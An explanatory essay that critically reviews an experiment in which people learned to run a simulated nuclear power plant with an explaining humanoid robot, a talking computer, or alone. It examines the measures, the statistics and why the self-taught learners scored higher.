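# Learning from a robot that explains itself, compared with learning alone

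## What does it mean to learn from a robot that explains?

An explainable robot can give reasons for its suggestions or actions in a form a person can use. Engineers build such robots largely so that users understand what the machine does and why, and they expect this understanding to lead to trust and ease of use (Gebellí, Garell and colleagues, 2025, *Dynamics of Mental Models*). Some researchers have also tried using these robots to help people learn a task. It is surprisingly hard to test whether a person learns more with such a robot than by practising alone.

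*Let people fail!* (Matarese, Rea and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 55 people learned to run a simulated nuclear power plant with a childlike humanoid robot, with a talking computer or alone. Nobody told them the plant's goals or rules, so they had to work these out themselves, using a control panel with twelve actions. A learner sitting with the robot might choose to lower the regulatory rods, then press a button to ask the robot what it would do. The robot might answer aloud that it would add water to the steam generator. If she pressed another button to ask why, it would explain that the water level in the steam generator was at 25 or below, which is dangerously low. She could then switch to the robot's action or keep her own, and nothing would change in the plant until she confirmed her choice. The robot could not touch the panel and spoke only when asked.

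The robot gives a suggestion when it names the action it would take. Suggestions could teach the learner which action suits the current state, and after enough of them she may choose the same actions unprompted. But a suggestion doesn't show her which part of the state mattered. The plant has eight changing features, and the robot might suggest adding water because of any of them.

An explanation gives the reason for the robot's suggestion. It names a feature, sometimes with a threshold, so a learner who understands it can apply it to states she has not seen. How much she learns depends on what the reason contains. In his thesis, *XAI in HRI*, Matarese (2023) gives "because the fuel rods are up" as another of the robot's explanations. From this, the learner can tell what the robot's rule checks, but not what fuel rods do or what would happen if she ignored the rule. Several reasons are usually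 true at once, so the robot has to select one. A classical explanation names the feature most important to the robot's decision, whatever the learner had in mind, while a contrastive explanation gives the reason the robot's action is better than the one she chose.

Feedback on an error comes after the learner has acted, and it can show her what her action led to. The plant provides some of this feedback without a robot, because certain states damage the plant and restart it, and a robot can add more. In a study described by the Berlin research cluster Science of Intelligence, Ackermann and colleagues looked at how 90 adults responded to automated feedback on failure in a robot-supported task. Sometimes the feedback came with a hint that either helped the learner think the task through or asked her to reflect on her strategy. By contrast, a learner who accepts good advice before acting avoids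 the error and never sees its consequences, which is one reason to suspect that good advice might hinder her learning in some way.

### Three comparisons

Whether a robot "helps people learn" depends on what it is compared with. An experimenter can compare people who have the robot's help with people who practise the same task for the same time without help. She can also compare suggestions with and without reasons to isolate what the explanation adds, or compare the same advice delivered by a robot and on a screen to isolate what the robot's body adds.

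To show whether people learn more with a robot than alone, a study must compare people who receive help with people who don't. A robot that explains could teach better than a tablet or a robot that only suggests, even if everyone who received advice learned less than people who worked alone. The plant experiment makes this comparison, and also compares a robot with a talking computer. It has no group that received suggestions without access to reasons, so it cannot isolate the effect of explaining.

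The measured benefit of a robot depends a good deal on what it is compared with. In *Social robots*, de Winter, Dodou and colleagues (2026) gathered 146 studies in which a physical robot trained people in cognitive skills, 78 of them with a control group. They express each result as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. The robots' average advantage was 0.75 over no training and 0.31 over human teachers. The second figure combines studies where the robot worked alongside a teacher, which averaged 0.88, with studies where it replaced one, which averaged −0.06. They describe the earlier evidence comparing robots with tablets and other screens as contentious, with studies on both sides. These averages count small studies as heavily as large ones and include some studies without random assignment,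 so the second decimal place is not very reliable.

Even the 0.75 comes from comparisons with people who had no training or instruction at all, and they are easy to outperform. A self-taught learner at the plant has had half an hour of trying things out, so the 0.75 doesn't show how instruction compares with learning alone.

### Doing well with help, and learning

Assisted performance is how well a person does while help is available. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as a relatively permanent change in behaviour or knowledge that supports long-term retention and transfer to new situations. Learning is harder to observe, because an experimenter sees only performance during practice, and performance can rise and fall for temporary reasons.

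In a classic 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group found no food at the end until day 11, and up to then made about as many errors as rats that never got any. Once the food appeared, their errors dropped almost immediately to the level of rats that had found food from the start. They had been learning the maze all along, but their performance hadn't shown it. Soderstrom and Bjork also review the opposite cases, where people improve in practice but retain little. They add that the practice conditions that produce the most errors often produce the most learning.

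An invented example shows how this could happen at the plant. Two learners each make 20 decisions. One has the robot, follows nearly every suggestion and gets 18 right. The other works alone and gets 11 right. He twice lowers the regulatory rods without checking the water, and each time the reaction speeds up, the steam generator runs low and he has to restart. The next day both answer 20 questions, without the robot, about plant states they have not met. The learner who had the robot gets 9 right and the one who worked alone gets 14. The robot raised assisted performance by seven decisions but lowered learning by five questions. Someone who looked only at the practice session would have recommended the robot because they would not have seen the lower test score.

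Experiments with AI assistants have found that the advantage people gain with help can shrink or reverse when the help is removed. The strongest example is a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students, summarised in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). Unrestricted access to the language model GPT-4 improved students' performance in mathematics practice by 48%, but the same students then scored 17% below the control group on an exam without it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that, in a game scored in discs, people with AI help finished with 27.26 of 64 discs, against 21.52 for people without it. In later rounds without help, the difference shrank to a quarter of a disc, which chance could easily explain. Players who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.307), but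 this does not establish that the help made them worse.

Some of the damage looks avoidable. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that a tutor with built-in guidance largely removed the harm in the trial by Bastani and colleagues. It also cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues that detected neither a later loss of skill nor a lasting gain. Some of the evidence for harm also has flaws. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI on 12 practice problems solved fewer of the test problems that followed and skipped more of them. But the experimenters screened out people who could not do basic fractions, and such people in the AI group could pass by submitting the AI's answers. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that people who asked for help with logic puzzles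 did worse once the help was gone. People chose when to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more. Independent effort was still associated with larger gains in skill in a model that allowed for initial ability. None of these studies used a robot like the one at the panel, so they make the gap between assisted performance and learning plausible there but give little indication of its size.

### Trust, reliance and attention

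Trust is a person's belief that the robot will be right or will do its job. Reliance is acting on the robot's advice or leaving a job to it. Researchers do not always distinguish the two. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) reports that the field has no agreed definition of trust, and quotes a definition of trust as a form of reliance.

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, which don't all cover the same things. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two, one with an item on what percentage of the time the robot was reliable and another with an item on whether the way it moved made the person uneasy. Both produce a trust score, but a jerky, accurate robot might well score high on the first and low on the second.

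Trust and reliance tend to move together. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who reported more trust in an AI assistant accepted more of its wrong advice, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.78 across tasks. The researchers pooled interactions by trust level before calculating these correlations, and pooling usually makes a relationship look stronger than it is for any one person. People also rely on systems for reasons that have little to do with trust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list saving time, reducing workload and exploring what the system can do. A learner at the panel may follow the robot just to find out what happens.

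Over-reliance can mean following wrong advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) contrast this with under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. They point out that counting how often people agree with an AI doesn't show whether their reliance is sound, because the count ignores whether the advice was correct. To measure over-reliance in this sense, the robot has to be wrong some of the time. The tutoring experiment in *Charm or Harm?* (Bruzzo, Matarese and colleagues, 2024) used both correct and incorrect guidance.

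Over-reliance can also mean leaning on help so much that one's own learning suffers, which can happen even when the advice is perfect. Ibrahim and colleagues call a long-run pattern of this kind overdependence and distinguish it from following wrong advice, since either can occur without the other. When Matarese and colleagues write that their participants seemed to over-rely on the robot and the computer, they must mean the kind that harms learning. The suggestions came from a program that, by their account, ran the simulated plant optimally, so participants had hardly any wrong advice to follow.

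Attention is what a learner is taking in and working on at a given moment. Advocates of robot tutors argue that a physical robot that gestures and looks at students holds their attention better than a screen. de Winter and colleagues also cite studies in which a robot's sociable behaviour made it less effective, or its engaging features distracted students from the material. The learner at the panel has to watch the gauges as well as the robot, and she may benefit more from attending to the reasons it gives than to its face.

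### What the measures record

Experimenters cannot observe learning, trust or attention directly. They count and time things, and then interpret.

| Measure | What it records directly | What someone has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Action count | How many actions the learner carried out. | Whether she tried many different things or repeated a few. |
| Errors made | How many times she brought about a bad outcome, such as damage that restarts the plant. | Whether she was exploring, confused or careless. |
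| Errors noticed | How often she reported, corrected or refused something wrong. | Whether her silence means she missed an error, since she may have seen it and gone along. |
| Decision time | How long she took to complete one step. | Whether a short time means confidence, habit or carelessness. |
| Gaze | Where her eyes pointed, and for how long. | Whether she was thinking about what she looked at. |
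| Test score | How many questions she answered correctly on that occasion. | Whether she understands the task, will remember it and can use it elsewhere. |

Decision time is probably the hardest of these measures to interpret. Matarese and colleagues describe faster decisions among some of their computer-assisted learners as a sign of confidence in one passage and as a sign that behaviour had become automatic in another, and the timings fit both readings. Action counts have a simpler problem. In a session of fixed length, a learner who waits for a robot to finish speaking has less time to act, whatever she is thinking.

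In the plant experiment, an anomaly is a state that damages the plant and restarts it. Matarese and colleagues treat the number of anomalies in training as a good estimate of exploration, meaning trying actions to find out what they do, including actions that fail. That seems fair for a learner who damages the plant five times in five different ways, but a learner who damages it five times in the same way gets the same count. The count also doesn't show whether either learner understood what had gone wrong.

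A test without help comes closest to measuring learning, but its timing matters. In the plant experiment, people took the test soon after practising, so by Soderstrom and Bjork's definition their scores may still reflect temporary performance. Only a delayed test can show retention. Asking learners how well they understand is a poor substitute for a test. Gebellí and colleagues followed 31 nursing staff over five weeks as they worked around a robot that patrolled patients' rooms. On topics where the staff lacked enough information, they felt they understood the robot better with exposure, but their answers to factual questions about it did not improve.

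## How was learning with a robot compared with learning alone?

The plant experiment had five groups of about 11 people. Two groups learned with iCub, a childlike humanoid robot, which gave one group classical explanations and the other contrastive ones. Two more learned with a computer that spoke its answers, again with one type of explanation each. The fifth group was self-taught and had nobody to ask. Matarese and colleagues report 22 people with the robot, 22 with the computer and 11 self-taught, for a total of 55. In his thesis, Matarese gives 21, 21 and 10 for what is clearly the same experiment, since the statistics are identical.

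The analysis probably used the smaller numbers of participants, at least for the robot group. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect, and it depends partly on how many people took part. The p-values that Matarese and colleagues report for the robot group's correlations match a group of 21 people, and would be slightly lower with 22. A difference of three people is unlikely to change the conclusions.

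Matarese and colleagues posted the experiment as a preprint, without peer review, in November 2024. Neither a peer-reviewed version nor a replication seems to have appeared since. *How informative is your XAI?* (2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, describes their method for measuring what people learn. It has no results from participants, but it comes with code for the simulated plant and the multiple-choice test, so other researchers could repeat much of the experiment fairly easily.

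The groups differed in more than the help they had. The robot and self-taught groups took part in Genoa, Italy, and the computer group in Paderborn, Germany, so differences between the robot and computer groups could be partly due to the country. The self-taught group was added later, in what Matarese describes as a further study, which the team decided on after finding that the two types of explanation taught people about equally well. People therefore cannot have been randomly assigned to learn with help or alone. Although the robot and self-taught groups were in the same city, people who sign up at different times can differ in ways nobody measures.

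The researchers checked what people knew beforehand by asking everyone to describe how a nuclear power plant works. Two student colleagues sorted the answers into no knowledge, some and a lot. The differences between the five groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.078). The computer group seemed to know slightly more, which Matarese and colleagues attributed to Germany's more recent use of nuclear power. The check is weak because it spreads about 55 people over 15 combinations of group and knowledge level, an average of fewer than four in each. But if the computer group did know more at the start, that could not explain why the self-taught group did better on the final test.

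### The simulated plant

Four of the plant's eight features are quantities: core pressure, water temperature, the steam generator's water level and the reactor's power. The other four are the positions of its rods. Safety rods and fuel rods can be up or down, while sustain rods and regulatory rods can be up, in the middle or down, which allows 36 combinations. A learner can move rods, add water to the steam generator or skip to the next step. The ten rod positions, adding water and skipping would account for the panel's twelve actions.

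The hidden goals are to produce as much energy as possible and to keep the plant in equilibrium, and these conflict. Lowering the regulatory rods during fission speeds up the reaction, so the plant produces more electricity but also heats up and uses water faster. Lowering the safety rods stops fission, so the core cools and the water level holds steady, but the plant produces no electricity. The reactor's power also declines steadily as the fuel weakens, so a setting that works now may stop working later in the session.

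Each step represents ten seconds, or 1/360 of an hour. At the end of a step, the program updates the features according to the rods' positions and divides the reactor's power by 360 to get the energy produced. A reactor running at 720 megawatts, for example, would produce 2 megawatt-hours per step.

Matarese and colleagues chose a nuclear plant because most people know nothing about running one and its rules are simple enough for a program to learn. Knowing about real reactors might even mislead people, because operators of a real pressurised-water reactor lower control rods into the core to slow the reaction, whereas lowering the regulatory rods in the simulation speeds it up.

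### Training, a run without help and a test

Training lasted 30 minutes. Learners with the robot or the computer had to choose an action before they could ask for advice, and confirm one afterwards. This let the researchers tell whether a learner had already chosen the recommended action, switched to it or kept a different one.

In their original plan, described in *How much informative is your XAI?* (2023), Matarese, Rea and Sciutti expected people to ask questions only when they did not know what to do. They also gave each step a fixed length, such as ten seconds, after which the program would skip ahead by itself. In the procedure that Matarese reports, the plant waited until the learner confirmed, and ten seconds was only the time the researchers expected a step to take. A learner who took ten seconds a step could fit 180 steps into the half hour, while one who took 20 could fit in 90,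 so asking questions left time for fewer practice steps.

If the self-taught group could act with a single press, while learners with the robot had to choose and then confirm, some of the group's faster decisions would be due to the panel rather than to how they thought. Matarese writes that the self-taught group's experiment used the same methods as the earlier one, apart from the questions. This implies that they also had to confirm their choices, though he does not say so outright. Even if the presses were the same, the decisions differed slightly, because a learner with the robot had to decide whether to ask, including on steps where she asked nothing.

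After training, everyone ran the plant for ten minutes without help, trying to do as well as possible. They then filled in a questionnaire and took the test. So the experiment compares 30 minutes with help followed by ten without help to 40 minutes without help. Assisted learners could practise on their own during the last ten minutes, which probably narrowed any gap between the groups on the test.

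The test began with two open-ended questions about how the plant worked and how the robot or computer worked. Multiple-choice questions followed, each with four options, so guessing would get about a quarter of them right. Matarese says there were 34, but the parts he lists add up to 28: two about the task's goals, four about what the rods are for, nine about the plant's rules, and 13 scenario questions about the effect of an action in a given state of the plant. Scenario questions make up nearly half of the listed items, so the overall score depends heavily on them.

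### How the robot arrives at a suggestion and a reason

The robot and the computer used the same decision tree, a branching series of tests on the plant's features. Each test checks whether one feature is at or below a threshold, such as a water level of 25, and the result determines which branch the program follows. The program continues until it reaches an end point, called a leaf. Every leaf has a Q-value for each action, which estimates the long-run reward from taking that action now. The robot suggests the action with the highest Q-value.

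Matarese and colleagues had no records of good plant operation for the program to copy, so they used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. They rewarded it for producing energy without damaging the plant and for choosing actions that changed something. The learning algorithm, Conservative Q-Improvement, starts with a small tree and adds a test only when that improves the program's decisions.

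When asked why it made a suggestion, the robot names one of the tests on the path to that suggestion. Its reasons are therefore conditions the program checked, which is an advantage over methods that explain a complicated model by building a simpler approximation of it.

But scenario questions test whether a learner knows what happens after she acts, and these reasons are about when to act. The tree contains estimates of reward rather than a description of how one part of the plant affects another. Reasons taken from it therefore can't directly show how quickly the water level falls after she lowers the regulatory rods, and she would have to learn that by watching the gauges.

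### Two ways to choose a reason

A small invented decision tree shows how the two types of explanation differ. The program first checks the safety rods. If they are down, the robot suggests raising them. If they are up, the program checks the pressure. If the pressure is above 120, the robot suggests raising the regulatory rods. Otherwise, the program checks the water level in the steam generator. If the level is 25 or below, the robot suggests adding water, and if it is above 25, the robot suggests lowering the regulatory rods.

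Suppose the safety rods are up, the pressure is 90 and the water level is 20. The robot suggests adding water and can give any of three true reasons. Under the classical rule, it gives the unused reason nearest the top of the tree, where the algorithm puts the most important features. Under the contrastive rule, it compares the path to its own action with the path to the action the learner indicated, and gives the test where the two paths split.

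| Action the learner indicated | Classical reason, first time she asks | Contrastive reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the regulatory rods | The safety rods are up. | The water level is 25 or below. |
| Raise the regulatory rods | The safety rods are up. | The pressure is 120 or below. |
| Raise the safety rods | The safety rods are up. | The safety rods are up. |

The classical reason is little help to a learner who wanted to lower the regulatory rods. The safety rods have to be up for that action too, so their position does not explain why adding water is better. The contrastive reason does explain it, because the robot would have agreed with her if there had been more water in the steam generator.

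The classical robot's explanations improve if she keeps asking. It doesn't repeat reasons, so it would mention the pressure the second time and the water the third. Both rules use the same set of reasons and differ only in which one the robot gives. Matarese suspects that this difference was too slight to change what people understood about the plant, which seems plausible for anyone who asked often.

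The two rules led to different explanations in practice. With the computer, 22% of classical explanations and 7% of contrastive ones were about temperature, while 19% of classical explanations and 30% of contrastive ones were about water in the steam generator. With the robot, 22% of classical explanations and 10% of contrastive ones were about pressure, while 5% and 14% were about safety rods. Some of these differences may be due to the learners' actions, which determined which states the plant got into. Classical explanations were also about a word longer.

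Under both rules, the regulatory rods and the fuel rods each came up in at most 3% of explanations, even though the regulatory rods are one way to speed up the reaction. A learner who wanted to know what the regulatory rods did had to move them and see.

### Information power

The researchers wanted a measure of explanations that did not depend on whether people liked them or performed well while using them. They settled on information power, which starts from how many of the task's rules a learner knows by the end. For one learner, the formula is:

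IP = a × (γ₁ × L₁/R₁ + γ₂ × L₂/R₂ + … + γₖ × Lₖ/Rₖ)

Here *a* is the accuracy of the AI model, from 0 to 1, and *k* is the number of features. For each feature, *R* is the number of rules that involve it, *L* is the number of those rules the learner has learned, and γ is a weight for how hard they are to learn. The weights add up to 1. The information power of the system is the average of the result over all learners.

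With a model whose accuracy is 1 and a task with two equally weighted features, a learner who knows 3 of the 4 rules about one feature and 1 of the 2 about the other scores 1 × (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.625. Counting rules would give her 4 out of 6, or about 0.67. The formula gives a lower score because the feature she knows less about has fewer rules but the same weight. If the model were right 80% of the time, the same knowledge would score 0.5.

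*How informative is your XAI?* offers two ways to set the weights, either making them equal or basing them on how many questions people needed to ask before they understood each feature. For the experiment, Matarese used the simplest version, with every rule equally important and the accuracy set to 1. A perfect test therefore scored 1, and information power was little more than the share of test questions a person got right.

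The formula does not measure the effect of the robot's explanations alone, because it also includes what people learn from the plant. For example, people at the panel move a rod, see the temperature rise and remember it. Matarese and colleagues argued in their 2023 plan that if learners start out knowing nothing about the task, whatever they know at the end must have come from interacting with the system. But someone learning alone would also get a score, despite receiving no explanations.

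The self-taught group's average score measures how much people can learn from the plant without explanations, and the robot's contribution is whatever its learners score above that. If they score below it, the robot's help hindered their learning more than it aided it, even if their information power looks high on its own. The 2023 plan was to compare only two types of explanation, which could not have revealed this.

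### What the researchers expected

Matarese and colleagues made three main predictions. They expected contrastive explanations to give people a more accurate understanding of the task than classical ones. They expected people to learn about equally well with the robot and the computer, and to learn more with either than without help. They also expected the robot to persuade people more than the computer, and people's personalities to play a larger part, because working with a robot is more social.

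Matarese states the prediction about help more bluntly in his thesis, where he expects the lack of explanations to penalise the self-taught group. This was reasonable, because an expert that ran the plant optimally was available at every step and could give in one sentence a rule that might take a beginner many attempts to discover. The self-taught group's higher test score is somewhat easier to believe because the researchers expected the opposite.

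With about 11 people in each group, though, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences. By the usual calculation, two groups of 11 have an 80% chance of showing a significant difference if the true difference is about 1.25 standard deviations. De Winter and colleagues found an average difference of only 0.75 when they compared learning from a robot with no training at all. Matarese and colleagues also corrected for multiple comparisons when they compared all five groups, so a difference would have to be even larger to be detected reliably. They reject their prediction about contrastive explanations because the test scores were similar, but we can conclude only that any advantage was probably not very large.

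## How did people train with and without explanations?

During the half hour of training, the self-taught group took more actions, produced more energy and damaged the plant more often than any of the assisted groups. To test these differences, Matarese and colleagues first calculated F, which measures how far apart the five groups' averages are relative to how much people vary within a group. F should be around 1 if the groups differ only by chance. They then compared the self-taught group with each assisted group by calculating t, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the uncertainty in that difference.

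| Training measure | F, all five groups | t, computer, classical | t, computer, contrastive | t, robot, classical | t, robot, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 8.66 | 5.56 | 3.65 | 4.46 | 3.24 |
| Energy produced | 10.9 | 5.94 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 3.99 |
| Anomalies | 6.86 | 3.77 | 3.35 | 4.68 | 4.26 |
| Steps that produced energy | 6.52 | 3.29 | 4.82 | 3.77 | no significant difference reported |

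Every t-value in the table is significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and a larger value means the self-taught group was further ahead.

Matarese and colleagues give the groups' averages only in charts, without stating how many more actions the self-taught group took. With 10 or 11 people in each group, dividing the t-values by about 2.3 gives a rough estimate of the differences in standard deviations. By that estimate, the self-taught group was ahead by 1.4 to 2.4 standard deviations on actions, 1.7 to 2.6 on energy and 1.5 to 2.0 on anomalies. At 1.4, a self-taught learner picked at random would take more actions than a randomly picked assisted learner about five times in six.

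These differences are large, but small experiments tend to overestimate the effects they detect. The four comparisons in each row also use the same ten or eleven self-taught people, so if those people happened to be unusually quick, all four comparisons would be skewed.

The results for steps that produced energy don't quite fit the others. The computer group with contrastive explanations was closer than the other computer group to the self-taught group on actions and energy, but further behind the self-taught group on steps that produced energy. Matarese and colleagues may have swapped the two values, since they also list the groups in a different order there.

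### What the action count shows

Asking questions took up some of the half hour. Suppose two learners each take 12 seconds per step. The one who works alone completes 150 steps in 30 minutes. The other asks the robot for help on half of her steps, which adds 15 seconds each time for pressing the buttons, listening and reconsidering. She averages 19.5 seconds per step and completes about 92 steps. Her action count is almost 40% lower, even though she thinks as quickly as he does and is just as willing to try things.

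The same applies to energy, because each step adds ten simulated seconds of output. The learner who works alone therefore runs the plant for 25 simulated minutes, and the one who asks runs it for about 15. If both keep the reactor at 720 megawatts, the learner working alone produces 300 megawatt-hours and the other produces 184. The self-taught group's higher total doesn't show that they ran the plant better. Energy per step would be a fairer measure, but Matarese and colleagues do not compare the groups on it.

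Some evidence indicates that asking the robot for suggestions led people to take fewer actions. Among those who learned with the robot, Matarese found that people who switched to its suggestions more often also asked for suggestions on a larger share of steps (a correlation of 0.731) and took fewer actions (−0.747). But nobody assigned people to ask more or less, and cautious people might both ask often and act slowly.

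The count probably includes skips, so a learner who presses skip 50 times and watches the gauges would have the same count as one who moves the rods 50 times.

Matarese and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their results would hold if everyone had a fixed number of steps instead of a fixed time. Fixing the steps would show whether people learn more from each step when they have help, but conditions would still be unequal, because learners who asked questions would spend longer at the plant. Fixing the time shows whether half an hour is better spent with the robot or alone, so the time people spend listening to the robot should count against it.

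### Faster decisions on steps without questions

In a session of fixed length, taking more actions and spending less time on each are almost the same result. The decision times add something because Matarese and colleagues also looked separately at steps where the assisted learners asked nothing. The self-taught group was still faster, with a t-value of −3.62 against the computer groups and −4.12 against the robot groups. (The values are negative because the self-taught group's times were shorter.)

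Waiting for answers can't explain this, because the assisted learners received no answers on these steps. If anything, the comparison should favour them, since they presumably asked about the harder decisions and made the easier ones unaided.

Some of the gap could come from the panel, from the time an assisted learner spends deciding whether to ask, or from differences in practice. Matarese and colleagues divided each person's training steps into 20 equal slices and compared matching slices. Halfway through, the self-taught learner in the example above has completed 75 steps, while the one with the robot has completed 46. The self-taught learner has had more practice by then and is probably quicker. He may also have restarted the plant more often, in which case he could get through the opening moves without much thought.

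Matarese and colleagues speculate that people working alone felt no pressure to avoid damage in front of an expert. Such pressure might well make people slower and more careful. But an assisted learner might also slow down because she is trying to apply a reason the robot gave her earlier, in which case her slower decisions would be a sign of learning.

The self-taught volunteers joined later than the others and may simply have been quicker. This seems less likely because Matarese and colleagues found no behavioural differences between them and the assisted learners in the ten-minute run without help, where naturally quick people should have stayed ahead. But with so few participants, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference.

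The evidence on decision times is also weaker than it appears from the p-values. Matarese and colleagues compare the two types of explanation from the computer and report p = 0.02 for t = 2.3 and p = 0.03 for t = 2.19. With 21 or 22 people, those t-values would give p-values of about 0.03 and 0.04. The tests therefore seem to have used more data points than there were people, probably by treating the slices as separate observations. Twenty slices from one person tend to resemble each other, so they contain much less information than one slice from each of 20 people. The tests of the self-taught group's decision times probably have the same problem.

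### Exploration or error

Matarese and colleagues interpret the self-taught group's extra anomalies as exploration, and there is a good case for this. The researchers told people to use training to understand the plant's objectives and rules, and asked them to perform well only in the run that followed. Damaging the plant in training therefore led to little more than a restart, and someone who wanted to know how hot the core could safely get had to let it heat up. The self-taught group also did best on the final test, which would be surprising if they had learned nothing from half an hour of mistakes.

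The extra anomalies could also be errors. A learner who doesn't know that the steam generator needs water may let it run low. The self-taught learners had nobody to ask, while the assisted learners could consult an expert at every step and would probably have caused fewer anomalies even if they had been just as curious. In both the computer and robot groups, people who more often kept their own choice when it differed from the advice caused more anomalies, with correlations of 0.581 and 0.593. This fits either interpretation, since people may reject advice to try something out or because they wrongly think they know better.

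Matarese and colleagues report only damage totals, not how often each person repeated the same kind of damage, which would help to tell exploration from error. They also do not report whether the self-taught people who caused the most anomalies got the highest test scores, which would more directly test their claim that anomalies are a good estimate of useful exploration. A measure that did not depend on damage, such as how many of the 36 rod combinations each learner tried, would be better still.

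Whether a learner lets the water run low by accident or on purpose may make little difference to how much he learns from it, provided he works out what went wrong.

### Anomalies per action

The self-taught group may have caused more anomalies just because they took more actions. If both learners in the earlier example damage the plant once every 15 steps, he causes ten anomalies and she causes about six. Neither Matarese and colleagues nor Matarese in his thesis reports whether anomalies per action differed between the self-taught and assisted groups, which is probably the most important omission from the account of training.

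Matarese calculated an anomaly rate for the assisted learners, presumably the number of anomalies divided by the number of steps. With the robot, people who switched to its suggestions more often caused fewer anomalies in total (a correlation of −0.558), but he reports no significant correlation with their anomaly rate. Some of the reduction may therefore be due to their taking fewer actions. Their choice of actions seems to have mattered too, because people who more often kept their own choice against the advice had a higher anomaly rate, with correlations of 0.492 for the computer and 0.475 for the robot.

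The comparisons with the self-taught group also suggest that the number of anomalies did not depend only on the number of actions. The robot groups were closer to the self-taught group in actions than the computer groups were, but further below it in anomalies. People with the robot therefore seem to have acted slightly more often than people with the computer but damaged the plant slightly less. These small differences could be due to chance, and the robot and computer groups were in different countries.

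If the self-taught group turned out to explore at the same rate as everyone else, they could still have explored more in total because they had more turns. But there would be less reason to think that the presence of an expert had made the others timid, since having fewer turns could explain the difference by itself.

### Classical and contrastive explanations

With the computer, people who received contrastive explanations made decisions faster and took more actions (p = 0.039) in training than people who received classical ones. They were faster when they asked for a suggestion or a reason, but not when they asked nothing. The two groups asked questions with similar frequency and caused a similar number of anomalies. Matarese and colleagues found no significant effect of explanation type on decision times or number of actions with the robot.

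The length of the explanations probably doesn't account for the difference in speed. Contrastive explanations were about one word shorter, which would save less than a second of speech, as Matarese and colleagues point out. The robot's contrastive explanations were shorter by about the same amount, but people who heard them were not significantly faster. A contrastive reason may be quicker to use because it bears directly on the choice between the learner's action and the computer's.

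There are several reasons to be cautious about the effect on actions. Matarese had expected no particular difference in behaviour between the two types of explanation, so the result did not confirm a prediction. He and his colleagues also tested many measures, which makes it easy to get a p-value of 0.039 by chance. The five-group comparison gives weaker support for the effect. Subtracting one computer group's t-value from the other's gives a t of about 1.9 for the difference between them, which would not be significant even without the correction for multiple comparisons.

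The same subtraction suggests that people who received contrastive explanations from the robot also took more actions than those who received classical ones, by about half a standard deviation, compared with about 0.8 for the computer. The differences in energy were in the same direction and about the same size with the robot as with the computer. An experiment with 10 or 11 people in each group would usually miss an effect of half a standard deviation, so these results don't show that contrastive explanations speed people up only when they come from a computer. Matarese and colleagues do not report a test of whether the effect differed between the computer and the robot.

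### The run without help

Matarese and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how the two computer groups behaved in the ten-minute run without help after training. In their results, they report no differences in behaviour between people who had received contrastive explanations and those who had received classical ones, but then report that the contrastive group made decisions significantly faster (t = 4.4, p < 0.001). In their discussion, they write that this group also took more actions and produced more energy, both in training and in the later run. The thesis contains the same contradiction.

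The way Matarese and colleagues tested the differences may explain some of this. In a run of fixed length, people who decide faster must complete more steps, so the contrastive group probably took more actions. A test on about 21 people could miss that difference, while a test that counts many slices from each person could easily find a difference in decision time. The claim about energy is harder to support, because they report no test comparing the two computer groups' energy production in either phase.

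The contrastive group was clearly faster in the run without help, where nobody could ask anything. This raises doubt about whether the explanations caused the faster decisions in training. Matarese and colleagues argue that they did, because the two groups took about equally long on training steps where nobody asked anything. But the contrastive group may have developed a quicker way of working that showed only later, or it may have included more people who were quick once they knew the task. According to both the results and the discussion, the robot groups' behaviour in the run without help did not differ by type of explanation.

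## Who understood the task better afterwards?

Once the help was gone, the self-taught group ran the plant about as well as everyone else, then scored higher on the test. Matarese and colleagues had expected the assisted learners to do better.

They report no behavioural differences between the self-taught group and the others in the ten-minute run, but give no figures for that comparison. Even if they pooled all the assisted learners, they would have been comparing about 10 people with about 42, and could reliably detect only a difference of roughly one standard deviation or more. Either group may therefore have been moderately better. Still, the self-taught group had led on energy in training by at least 1.7 standard deviations, and that lead would probably have shown up again if it had come from greater skill rather than from having nobody to stop and ask.

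In training, the program recorded how often each assisted learner's first choice matched the advice she then heard. Matarese found that learners with more matches kept the plant producing energy for more steps in this later run (correlations of 0.624 for those using the computer and 0.647 for those with the robot) and had lower anomaly rates (−0.47 and −0.489). He and his colleagues conclude that these people had learned from the advice. But someone who had worked out for herself how the plant behaved would also tend to make the same choices as an expert program.

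In the robot group, people who reported feeling less in control of their actions produced more energy in the unaided run. Matarese and colleagues speculate that acting automatically helped them there. The result was only just significant and they tested many correlations, so it may well be due to chance. Even so, a learner might run the plant quite well by following a routine she doesn't understand, and the test was meant to detect that.

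### The test scores

The five groups' scores differed on the whole test (F = 3.99, p = 0.007) and more so on the scenario questions (F = 6.37, p < 0.001). According to the results section, the self-taught group scored higher than three of the four assisted groups (both computer groups and the robot group with contrastive explanations). The corrected p-values were between 0.013 and 0.036 for the whole test and between 0.001 and 0.003 for the scenario questions.

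Matarese and his colleagues show the scores only in a chart, but the t-values give a rough idea of the gaps. The self-taught group scored 1.3 to 1.5 standard deviations above those three groups on the whole test and 1.7 to 1.8 above them on the scenario questions. With a gap of 1.8, a randomly chosen self-taught learner would outscore a randomly chosen assisted learner about nine times in ten.

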